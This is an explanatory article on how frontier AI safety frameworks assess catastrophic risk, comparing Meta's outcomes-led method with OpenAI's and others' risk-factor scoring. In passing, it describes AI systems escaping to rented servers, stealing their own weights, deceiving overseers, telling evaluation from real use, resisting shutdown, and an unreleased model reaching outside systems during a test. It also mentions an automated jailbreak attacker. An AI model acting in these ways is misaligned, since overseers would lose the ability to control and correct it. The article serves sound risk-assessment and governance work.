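# Threat-model-based and risk-factor-based assessment of catastrophic risk in AI safety frameworks

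## What safety frameworks assess and the two ways of organising it

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer publishes its rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Frontier models are general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A typical framework lists the dangers the developer will test for, the test results that would count as alarming, and the steps the company must take if it gets such a result. It might have to guard the model more closely against theft, restrict who can use it, delay its release or stop training it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all do broadly the same job.

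METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) surveys twelve safety frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. METR itself introduced the idea of such frameworks. Most of these companies published theirs after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more have signed since. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each signatory promised to state the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. In late 2025, METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Organisations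 other than developers also write frameworks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites version 2.0 of a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI issued in July 2026.

The practice is about three years old. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. The Seoul commitments then spread the idea, and companies announced more than half of the frameworks counted in the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) in 2025 itself. Frameworks change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy in February 2026 and four further versions after it. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, explaining how its practices fit California's new statute on frontier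 AI and the European Union's Code of Practice. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by August the company was rewriting its main framework, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a cyber test.

### Which harms are in scope

Safety frameworks deal with catastrophic outcomes, meaning defined large-scale harms that the developer sets out to prevent. They leave most of the other harms that people associate with AI to other company policies. Frameworks share no numerical threshold for what counts as catastrophic. For comparison, the British government's register of national risks classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage.

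The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how members choose which risks their frameworks cover. A risk qualifies if the model makes it worse than existing tools already do, the damage would be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to extreme harm, and the damage could happen suddenly or be hard to reverse. Most members think three areas meet these criteria: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and dangerous autonomous behaviour by the AI system itself.

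The filter favours some harms over others. Showing a "credible path" requires something close to an account of how the harm happens, and a harm that builds up slowly is less likely to meet the condition about speed and irreversibility. A developer that applies all four conditions strictly has therefore made some choices about method before it runs any tests.

### What a threshold does

Safety frameworks rely on thresholds, which are set in advance and trigger a response when crossed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the resulting rules as "if-then commitments". In its example, a developer that finds a model can meaningfully help novices to create and use CBRN weapons will add stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. Setting thresholds early helps because a company will find it hard to judge impartially how much danger is too much once a valuable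 model is ready for sale.

Frameworks commonly require the developer to assess first whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if released without safeguards. If it does, the developer then assesses whether the planned safeguards reduce the danger enough for release or further training. A model that crosses a threshold can therefore still be released or trained further if its safeguards are adequate. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a human directing each step. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that designation, which required stronger safeguards.

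Many thresholds refer to uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's or group's ability to complete a harmful task, compared with working without it. Developers disagree about which baseline to use for this comparison. Some fix it at a date, so that the standard stays the same even if competitors become less careful. Others measure only what their model adds to the tools already on the market. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this second practice permits "risk creep", in which successive models each add a little risk without crossing a threshold while the total risk rises.

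### Four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes four quantities that a developer can use to set its thresholds.

| Threshold | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The computing resources that go into training a model | Any model whose training takes more than a set number of operations gets closer scrutiny |
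| Risk | The estimated probability and size of a harm | Aviation regulators cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour |
| Capability | What the model is able to do | The model can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal, transmissible pathogen |
| Outcome | Whether the model could bring about a scenario that ends in a named harm | The model would uniquely enable a small, unskilled group to carry out a biological attack |

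Compute is the easiest of these to measure, since a developer knows how much hardware it has used. But it is a poor guide to danger, because better algorithms let smaller models acquire abilities that once required much larger ones, and a very large model may be harmless. The Forum would use compute only as a first filter, to decide which models to examine more closely.

A risk threshold most directly addresses what people care about, which is how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. Aviation regulators can set one because they have long records of failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable history of catastrophes to base calculations on. They also face unprecedented kinds of failure, and the outcome depends on how people and institutions react.

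Capability thresholds became the most common kind because they avoid the worst of both problems. METR found them in nine of the twelve frameworks it reviewed. An evaluator can check whether a model is able to break into a hardened server without estimating the probability that somebody will use it to shut down a hospital, and the result is a much better indicator of danger than a count of computing operations. However, a developer can learn little from a capability alone about who will have access to the model or how well prepared the victims are. Developers must also still judge how much risk is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update points out that this judgement often stays implicit in the response a company chooses, such as restricted access or a delay.

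### One chain, two starting points

An argument that a model could contribute to a catastrophe usually has three parts, and they form a causal chain:

**model property → threat scenario → catastrophic outcome**

The model property may be a capability (what the model can do), such as applying expert knowledge of virology, or a propensity (what it tends to do), such as deceiving its supervisors. The threat scenario describes a causal path, including an actor, a series of steps and the capabilities those steps require. For example, a small group with little training wants to make a known biological agent, fails at the laboratory work, and asks a model for help with each failed step until the work succeeds. The catastrophic outcome is the attack that follows.

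An assessor can start from either end of this chain. In the threat-model-based approach, the assessor starts from the catastrophic outcome, identifies what would have to happen for it to occur, derives threat scenarios, and works out which abilities a model would need to play its part in them. Evaluators then test for those abilities. Meta's current framework follows this order. Because each test is derived from a threat scenario, the developer can say which catastrophe a given score is supposed to warn of.

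The risk-factor-based approach starts with risk factors, which are general properties of a model, such as autonomy or persuasiveness, that raise the chance of many different harms. For example, a model that can work unsupervised for several days could run a fraud, search a company's network for weaknesses, or copy itself to servers that its developer does not control. The assessor measures the level of each risk factor, without first choosing a specific scenario, and demands more caution as the level rises. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, is the usual example of a framework that leans towards this approach.

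The two names are descriptive labels rather than standard terms, and the frameworks do not use them. The Frontier Model Forum uses "threat modeling" for both approaches. It says that analysts may start with a catastrophic context, such as the use of a biological weapon, or with a model's capabilities and project how they might lead to harm, and that effective work "typically combines both approaches". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from outcomes but calls the model properties its analysis arrives at "key risk factors". The governments that met at Seoul, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, used "other relevant risk factors" to mean more or less anything that affects the danger, including where and how a company deploys a model. Most frameworks mix the two approaches, so the labels describe tendencies.

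Both threat-model-based and risk-factor-based assessment can produce capability thresholds, so a threshold alone does not show which approach a developer used. Suppose two developers both require extra safeguards once a model can complete a week of professional software work without help. One derived this threshold from a scenario in which a model escapes to rented servers and keeps itself running, which its experts judged would take about that much skill. The other thinks that autonomy at that level makes too many bad things easier. The two developers may even use the same test, but only the first relies on a scenario to justify the threshold.

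The two approaches differ in how they respond to changing circumstances. Suppose server rental companies find a reliable way to detect runaway models. The developer with the escape scenario now has grounds to raise or drop its threshold. The developer that tracks autonomy does not, though it already had a harder time explaining why it set the threshold at a week rather than a month. The Seoul commitments, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, require companies to explain how they decided on their thresholds. That explanation is a better guide to a company's approach than the threshold itself.

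In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits on AI development with perplexity as the shared metric, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). This proposal is an extreme case of the forward reading. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction, and it is about as general a property as a model has. It does not identify a weapon, attacker or victim, so a limit on it would restrict models by their overall capability, regardless of which harms people feared.

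### Indirect routes and the test of capture

In the biological example, the model helps someone carry out the harmful act. In an indirect route to catastrophe, the model instead changes conditions, such as the pace of AI progress or what people believe, and does not itself cause the harm. AI research acceleration, in which AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI systems, could produce dangerous abilities before companies and governments have prepared for them. Persuasion could change enough people's beliefs to distort an election or a government's response to a crisis, with many human decisions between the model's words and any eventual disaster.

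Developers have not treated these two alike. METR counts automated AI research among the three threat models most common in published frameworks, beside biological weapons and cyberattacks, whereas it places advanced persuasion among the capabilities that only some companies evaluate. A mention in a framework may amount to very little, however, so comparing the approaches takes a stricter standard than a count of mentions. A framework captures a route if it meets three conditions:

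1. It names the route.
2. It measures the route, with an evaluation or some other evidence that could show the danger rising.
3. It requires action when the measure crosses a set level.

A framework can fail at any of these points. A developer may describe persuasion as a serious concern but specify no way to test for it. It may test for persuasion and publish the score with every new model, but attach no consequence to any score. Or it may promise to halt development if it is about to lose control of a model, but not say what evidence would trigger the halt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found such gaps in the latest frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority. Without a quantitative threshold, it is hard to tell when a measure has crossed its level, and if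 nobody clearly has the authority to decide, the developer may never take the required action.

Capture is a modest standard because it concerns only the rules a developer has written down. A company can satisfy all three conditions with a threshold set far too high, or break its own rule when following it becomes expensive. Many of the measures in these frameworks remain voluntary, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* update cites a study in which AI companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. Their record was weakest on protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to run a model themselves.

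## The case for starting from outcomes and threat scenarios

Meta is the clearest example of a developer that works backwards from catastrophic outcomes, a method it calls "outcomes-led". It published its first framework, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025 and replaced it in April 2026 with version 2, renamed the Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

### From an outcome to a risk level

Meta starts with a list of disasters to prevent, which it draws up in workshops with its own experts and, where needed, outside specialists. For some risks, these include government officials, who have knowledge that a company lacks. The list has three chemical and biological entries: people with low or moderate skill become able to get known medium-impact weapons, highly skilled groups acquire high-impact weapons equivalent to known agents, and highly skilled groups develop biological weapons with new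 capabilities.

For each outcome, Meta's experts then write threat scenarios. A small cell of unskilled people might learn enough science to succeed at complex chemical or biological work, or might make an otherwise weak attack more damaging. A well-resourced group of skilled people might scale up production of a high-impact agent, or upgrade a lesser agent to match one. The division by skill matters because people with different skills need different things from a model. A novice mostly lacks explanations and help when an experiment fails. A trained virologist already has both and gains more from a model that can operate biological design software.

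Meta uses the scenarios to list the abilities a model would need, which it calls enabling capabilities. For the unskilled cell, its examples include doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant speciality and the ability to summarise technical material for a non-expert. For some skilled groups, it adds the ability to run workflows with design tools. Meta does not publish the full steps of its scenarios or the full list of capabilities, because it is still weighing transparency against security. This caution is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot check the full derivation.

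Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers a model the company released in July, and most of its biological tests correspond to a kind of attacker. The Virology Capabilities Test measures practical troubleshooting of laboratory experiments, which is the help a novice would want. Another benchmark gives the model software tools and sets it the computational tasks involved in designing and assembling a complex genetic construct. Evaluators run these tests on a variant of the model without refusal training, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. If Meta is considering releasing the weights, it also trains the model further in the dangerous domain, as an outsider could. The aim is an upper estimate of what anyone could get out of the model.

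Finally, Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the model one of three risk levels. A model is "moderate or lower" if it could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario, and "high" if deploying it could. It is "critical" if merely continuing to develop it could contribute to a scenario, or if deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. These levels describe the model without safeguards. Before Meta deploys a "high" model, safeguards must reduce its risk to "moderate or lower".

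Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* applies this procedure to the first Muse Spark, the model behind the Meta AI assistant. Meta rated the model "high" for chemical and biological risk without safeguards. It then added refusals, detection of persistent misuse and long-term monitoring of suspicious users, and released the model. In version 2 of the framework, one example of adequate safeguards is a model that refuses or answers safely on at least 80% of the prompts in BioTIER, a biosecurity test set, and at least 40% under a typical range of attacks. Muse Spark refused 98% of the BioTIER prompts. Meta followed the same procedure in October 2026 with the more capable Muse Wonder. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, Meta could not rule out "high" chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and rated the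 remaining risk with them as moderate or lower.

### Which outcomes qualify

An outcome must meet all four criteria to be on Meta's list. These criteria are similar to the conditions that the Frontier Model Forum describes for its members.

Meta requires the outcome to be *plausible*, meaning that its experts can identify a causal path to the outcome and write at least one scenario along that path that evaluators can simulate. This excludes general unease about powerful AI, as well as dangers that may be real but that nobody can yet simulate. Meta keeps some of these dangers on a separate list for further research, including harm from drone swarms that act without human supervision.

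The outcome must be catastrophic, with devastating, large-scale and potentially irreversible effects. A wrong medical answer or a biased hiring recommendation does not qualify, however common it becomes.

The outcome must also be *net new*, meaning that nobody can currently use existing tools to bring it about at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same kind of actor. If a national laboratory can already make a certain nerve agent, that laboratory making it is not a new outcome, but four amateurs making it would be. Version 2 specifies that existing tools do not include general-purpose AI. Under version 1, a company could have argued that an outcome was no longer new because a rival's model already made it possible. This argument is one instance of a wider dispute over baselines.

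The last criterion is that the harm must be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that people feel it at once or have no feasible way to repair it. This excludes harms that society can correct as they build up over years, such as a gradual loss of trust in the news. As worded, the criterion would still include a slow harm that nobody could undo.

### Meta's reasons

The main argument in version 1 is that capabilities evolve with the technology, while the outcomes people want to prevent "tend to be more enduring" (Meta, 2025). A test of whether a model can write a convincing phishing email is out of date within a couple of years, but people will want to prevent a man-made epidemic long after that. A developer that ties its thresholds to the epidemic can replace its tests as needed without rethinking their purpose.

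Meta also wanted to concentrate on the most urgent dangers and avoid spreading its efforts across "a wide range of theoretical risks from particular capabilities". Specialists and time are scarce before a release, and scenarios can save both. For example, a developer that tracked scientific knowledge in general would probably see its models' knowledge of nuclear physics improve with every generation, and might reasonably worry about nuclear weapons. Meta looked at what an attacker would need and concluded that the main obstacle is getting the materials, which a model cannot supply. It therefore keeps nuclear and radiological risks under study but outside its formal thresholds.

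A related argument is that the method avoids "over-ascribing risk" to a model because of a single capability. Skill at troubleshooting virology experiments is useful to vaccine researchers, who far outnumber bioterrorists. If an AI developer restricted every model that did well on a virology exam, it would mostly hurt those researchers. With a scenario, the developer can justify restricting only the particular help that an attacker lacks.

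Other people can find mistakes in a scenario, which may be the best argument for Meta's approach, though Meta puts less emphasis on it. A microbiologist who thinks a certain agent is much harder to grow than Meta assumes can point to the wrong step and to the test that should change. It is much harder to argue with a bare statement that autonomy above some level is worrying. But outsiders can only check the parts of the scenario that Meta publishes.

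All these advantages depend on the analysis being right. If somebody found an easier way to get nuclear material, the knowledge that Meta had set aside would matter a great deal.

### A worked example from cybersecurity

Two of Meta's cybersecurity outcomes share a test procedure. In one, AI makes it much easier or cheaper to carry out an attack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, for example by breaking into a company's network and moving from machine to machine. In the other, AI finds and exploits critical flaws in popular software before its makers know about them. A third outcome, fraud and scams on a huge scale, has its own tests.

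Meta starts with simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a single vulnerable machine or solving a self-contained puzzle. The defences are minimal and the model gets no hints. Evaluators sort the challenges into categories, such as cryptography and web security, and score each one by pass@10. This is the probability that the model solves a challenge at least once in ten independent attempts. If its chance of success on a single attempt is *p*, then

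pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

A model that succeeds on 13% of single attempts at a challenge has a pass@10 of about 75%. This lenient scoring suits a test meant to rule out danger, because an attacker can also try ten times.

If a model scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" and does not need to run harder tests. If it scores 75% or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and will not deploy it in the planned setting until evaluators have finished the harder tests.

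Suppose a model, tested in just two categories, scores 62% on web security and 81% on cryptography. Meta does not average the categories, so the 81% is enough to make the model provisionally "high", even though its average of 71.5% is below the threshold. Evaluators then give it realistic tasks, such as attacking a corporate network of several machines with standard defences, or finding serious flaws in a large body of real code. Completing one of the hard network challenges from start to finish without setting off an alert, or producing working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software, would confirm the "high" rating. If the model can do nothing like this, its rating goes back to "moderate or lower". Meta would not have needed the harder tests if the model had scored 62% and 74%.

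The rating also depends on how Meta plans to release the model. Evaluators give the model extra tools if it will run in Meta's own apps or be available to outside developers, and they fine-tune it as well if Meta plans to publish the weights. If the hypothetical model reached 81% only after fine-tuning, Meta could offer it in an app without publishing the weights.

Meta's simple test is Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges. The first Muse Spark had an overall pass@10 of 79.0%, so it must have reached 75% in at least one category. It then completed none of ten realistic attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench, and Meta rated its cyber risk "moderate or lower". Irregular, the outside evaluator that developed CyScenarioBench, came to a similar view. Its *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes competent reconnaissance and some successful break-ins, but the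 model did not consistently combine these into longer operations.

Muse Spark 1.1, a few months later, scored 97.0% on Cybench and completed one of the ten scenarios, in one of 20 attempts. It gained a first foothold in six of them, up from three. It was still poor at turning known flaws into working attacks, succeeding with 5 out of 869 within two hours, compared with 216 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta decided that it could not rule out the "high" level and adopted that rating as a precaution. One success in 20 falls short of the "reliable and consistent success" that version 2 associates with "high", so Meta was stricter than its own wording required. Its decision to release the model then depended on the safeguards. An automated attacker that rewrote both the user's and the developer's instructions still got a prohibited answer to 3.9% of the most severe cyber requests in at least one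 of three tries.

Meta uses the scenarios to decide what to test for, but they do not determine the threshold score of 75. Meta has published no calculation that connects this score to a given amount of damage. Setting the threshold too high would be worse than setting it too low, because Meta could then skip the harder tests on a dangerous model, rather than just run some unnecessary ones.

### What changed between the two versions

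| | Version 1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main standard | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | The model could "substantially contribute to" one |
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate | Release | Deploy |
| Numerical test scores | None fixed; experts judge | Some, such as the 75% line |

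"Uniquely enable" was a very demanding standard. Meta defined it to mean that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. Taken literally, this meant that if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither would uniquely enable anything. To "substantially contribute", a model only has to be a material factor in the outcome. Version 2 keeps "uniquely enable" as one of two ways a model can reach the critical level.

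Meta softened its response at the same time, so although more models will now cross a threshold, crossing one will restrict Meta less. Under version 1, "stop" meant that Meta would pause development, try to reduce the risk, and look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and test the model again, and the model could drop to "high". This was partly reasonable, because an attacker who is still stuck at a later step cannot yet cause the catastrophe, but it also let Meta change the scenarios after a model had crossed the threshold. Version 2 relies instead on safeguards, which Meta has to validate before it goes ahead.

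Meta announced version 2 together with its safety report on Muse Spark, a model it rated "high" before safeguards. Version 1 labeled that level "do not release", so the timing raises some suspicion that Meta changed the rule because it was in the way. However, under version 1, Meta was also supposed to use mitigations to bring "high" models down to moderate risk, and other developers' frameworks already allowed release with adequate safeguards.

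The two versions also give mixed evidence on durability. The chemical and biological outcomes barely changed in fourteen months, but Meta rewrote all three cybersecurity outcomes. Version 1 described the automated compromise of a network that followed best security practice, without specifying how much damage would result. The version 2 outcome requires large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, and its scenario assumes only the defences typical of that kind of target. Meta also added a new domain, loss of control, which concerns failures of the measures that let people direct or shut down an AI system. The disasters people fear may well be stable, but Meta's descriptions of them have been less stable, and the tests depend on those descriptions.

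### Karnofsky's tripwires

Two months before Meta published version 1, Holden Karnofsky (2024) made a similar case for the whole industry in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is married to the president of Anthropic and disclosed a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He complained that companies had published thresholds with little explanation of how they had arrived at them. He did not blame them much, since waiting for thorough research could have delayed their frameworks by years.

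Karnofsky uses the term "tripwire" for a capability threshold that triggers strong and possibly costly safeguards. A tripwire must connect to a plausible threat model. The safeguards must be hard to put in place, because a company doesn't need to commit in advance to easy ones that it can adopt as soon as the risk looks credible. The potential damage must also be very high. Karnofsky looked for a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or at least a nontrivial chance of one costing more than $100 billion. Finally, the capability should be likely to emerge fairly soon, and its description should be precise enough to guide the design of what he calls limit evals.

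A limit eval is the hardest test of a capability that anyone could realistically run. For biological weapons, evaluators might recruit capable people without relevant expertise, give them basic equipment and access to the model, and set them laboratory tasks as difficult as making a weapon, but using a harmless substitute for the pathogen. A control group would attempt the same tasks without the model. Karnofsky cites the Nth Country Experiment as a precedent, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had recently finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

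Such experiments are slow and expensive, so a company would usually run cheaper tests of skills that the limit eval requires. A model that fails these tests would presumably fail the limit eval too. Meta uses simple cyber challenges for the same reason. A model that passes the limit eval may still be unable to do the real task, but no practical test remains that could show this. Karnofsky thinks the company should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act accordingly.

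Karnofsky's method produced six candidates. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one covering amateurs and the other state programmes. Two concern cyberattacks. The last two are the automation of AI research and a dramatic fall in the cost of professional persuasion. These are indirect routes to catastrophe, so a developer that starts from threats can still find such routes. Whether it keeps them on its list depends largely on the filters it applies afterwards, and Karnofsky has no equivalent of Meta's rule that a harm must be immediate or beyond repair.

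Karnofsky and Meta also disagree about fraud. Karnofsky uses it as an example of a harm that his damage criterion excludes, because banks would probably respond to the first incidents with better detection before the losses became too large. Meta includes scams on its list. Meta may know more about scams because it runs some of the world's largest social networks, or Karnofsky may expect too much of banks. Either way, whether to include fraud depended on a judgement about how victims and institutions would react, rather than on the method alone.

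Karnofsky acknowledges that much of his list rests on such judgements. He and his collaborators made rough damage estimates after talking to company staff, government institutes and subject experts, and he thinks further analysis might remove some of the six. He found the damage from election manipulation hard to quantify, and considered the case for his cyber tripwires weaker than the case for some of the others. At the time, none of the six had a threat model set out in an in-depth public report.

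### Short lists and slow harms

Critics can object that any list of scenarios will be too short, and that Meta's criteria shorten it further by leaving out catastrophes that unfold slowly. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms are gradual or partly repairable and so may not meet all four criteria. It says these harms are serious and that its other safety and integrity processes deal with them.

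This is a sensible division of labour. A framework that can delay the release of a company's most valuable product needs rules that people can apply under pressure, and nobody can write a useful release test for every way AI might make society worse. Meta can also expand the list. It reviews the framework at least once a year, repeats its threat modelling periodically, and uses user feedback, serious incidents and near misses to identify outcomes to add.

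The weakness is that Meta's framework does not specify what the other processes measure, or what result would oblige Meta to act. Meta may handle slow harms well or badly, but its framework does not capture them. It is also hard to predict which slow harms people will be able to repair. In version 2, Meta worries that as organisations come to rely on AI, human supervisors may gradually lose the skills they need to step in when a system goes wrong. This loss might look reversible at any point, and Meta includes it only among the threats that need more research.

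## The case for tracking general risk factors

A developer can also measure what a model can do before deciding how it might lead to a catastrophe. This idea is slightly older than safety frameworks. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) listed nine dangerous capabilities in May 2023, four months before Anthropic published the first framework. Its 21 authors included staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three companies that later pioneered safety frameworks.

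| Capability | What a model with this capability could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit flaws in computer systems and avoid detection once inside |
| Deception | Construct believable falsehoods and keep track of what it has to hide |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shape people's beliefs and get them to do things they otherwise would not |
| Political strategy | Plan how someone could gain and use political influence |
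| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons or help to build new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many dependent steps and adapt them to obstacles |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or make the people who build them much more productive |
| Situational awareness | Tell whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use |
| Self-proliferation | Break out of its environment, earn money and run other AI systems on rented computers |

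Weapons acquisition is closely tied to a specific catastrophe, whereas long-horizon planning would help bring about most kinds. Shevlane and colleagues' list of dangerous capabilities omits many broader skills, such as browsing the internet, although these could contribute to the same harms.

Shevlane and colleagues proposed a simple rule for interpreting the results. A developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developer did not intend. Evaluators then do not have to work out in advance who the attacker is or what they want. Separate "alignment evaluations" would examine the model's propensities, such as whether it seeks power or resists being shut down. Shevlane and colleagues still wanted a developer's tests to cover as many plausible threat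 models as possible.

### OpenAI's scorecard

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), a similar working procedure that shows the usual steps of a factor-based assessment.

The developer first chooses which factors to track. OpenAI chose cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. It counted deception as part of persuasion, and self-replication and AI research as part of autonomy, partly to keep the list short. Cybersecurity and CBRN weapons are closer to threat domains than to general properties. OpenAI chose all four by looking for the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover every catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision. Scenarios therefore influenced the choice of factors, but a model could reach a high level on a factor without anyone showing that it could complete a particular scenario.

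Next, the developer defines levels. OpenAI used four for each category and gave a reason for each. These are shortened versions of its definitions for the two most general categories:

| Level | Persuasion | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | As effective as a low-quality article | Takes single actions when told to |
| Medium | As effective as typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, such as a rented server |
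| High | As effective as a "country-wide change agent" | Completes open-ended machine learning tasks that are a significant step towards self-improvement |
| Critical | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Survives and copies itself with little instruction, steals its own weights, or does AI research fully autonomously |

The persuasion scale reflects the argument that strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, such as long personal conversations or a polished podcast, whereas a model can produce persuasive content up to its own capability level with almost none. OpenAI admitted that its levels were speculative and expected to revise them.

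Evaluators then score the model's risk without safeguards, and repeat the tests with safeguards in place. For the first score, they test the most dangerous versions they know how to make, including ones fine-tuned for misuse. OpenAI planned to run these tests before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled.

The developer also has to decide how to treat combinations of factors. OpenAI's rules took effect when any one category reached a given level, so in practice the highest score counted:

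overall level = max(cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, autonomy)

The rule is cautious in one respect, because weakness in other areas does not offset a dangerous skill. But it does not add scores together. A model with "medium" scores in cybersecurity, persuasion and autonomy might be able to run a phishing campaign, from choosing the victims to breaking into their accounts, and its overall score would still be "medium". Shevlane and colleagues expected the most dangerous cases to involve combinations of capabilities, and pointed out that a user, hired workers or another AI system could supply any ability a model lacked. OpenAI acknowledged that its categories were likely to interact but did not include a rule for this.

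Finally, the developer matches safeguards to levels. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its safeguards brought every category to "medium" or below, and continue developing it only if they brought every category to "high" or below. A "high" score before safeguards also required stronger security against theft. A "critical" score required dependable evidence that the model would not begin critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

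### Scoring by use, zone and system property

Developers still track general properties, although OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment or autonomous replication to their frameworks that year. Some organisations have also built whole methods around such properties.

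The chip maker NVIDIA scores each AI product from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three scores becomes its model risk (MR) score. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of object-recognition software. Software that monitors stock levels in a shop is low risk, but similar software that identifies surgical instruments scores higher because a mistake could hurt a patient. The shop's software would also score higher if it became an autonomous agent. The head of a business unit must approve a product at MR4, and an independent committee must approve one at MR5. NVIDIA can lower a product's score only by restricting what it can do or where it can run, not by adding ordinary safeguards.

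Any frontier model would score MR5 under NVIDIA's method, because it has a wide variety of undefined capabilities. NVIDIA was not developing frontier models when it published the method. A company developing them would learn from the score that it needed committee approval, but not whether this year's model was more dangerous than last year's.

NVIDIA then scores specific hazards, using this formula:

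risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The score ranges from 1 to 64. A frequent, permanent hazard that strikes instantly, randomly and unnoticed scores 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64. If it builds up gradually, it scores 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (2 + 2) = 40. NVIDIA therefore gives slow harms less weight but keeps them in the assessment. The numbers are rough, though. In a sample entry, Simkin and colleagues give disinformation a score of 49, which no combination of their published values can produce.

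Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into three zones for each of several risks, including persuasion, deception and self-replication. Green-zone models are suitable for routine deployment with monitoring, and yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Developers must suspend development or deployment of red-zone models. The laboratory sets the lines between zones by considering where a model will run, who or what might cause harm with it, and which capabilities they would need. The red lines are unacceptable outcomes, and the yellow lines are threat scenarios that could lead to them. The method is a hybrid because it bases these lines on threat models but reports many of its results by general property.

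The laboratory tested 18 models available by July 2025, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen. None crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, but none reached it for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. A factor's name can be misleading, however. The laboratory describes the risk of uncontrolled AI research as a model that appears to share its developers' objectives but secretly pursues a different one. This differs from how much the model speeds up research. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the assessment in February 2026.

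The latest document in this line applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, keep the red and yellow lines and also consider societal resilience. They argue that capability evaluations should trigger action earlier for these models, because the developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

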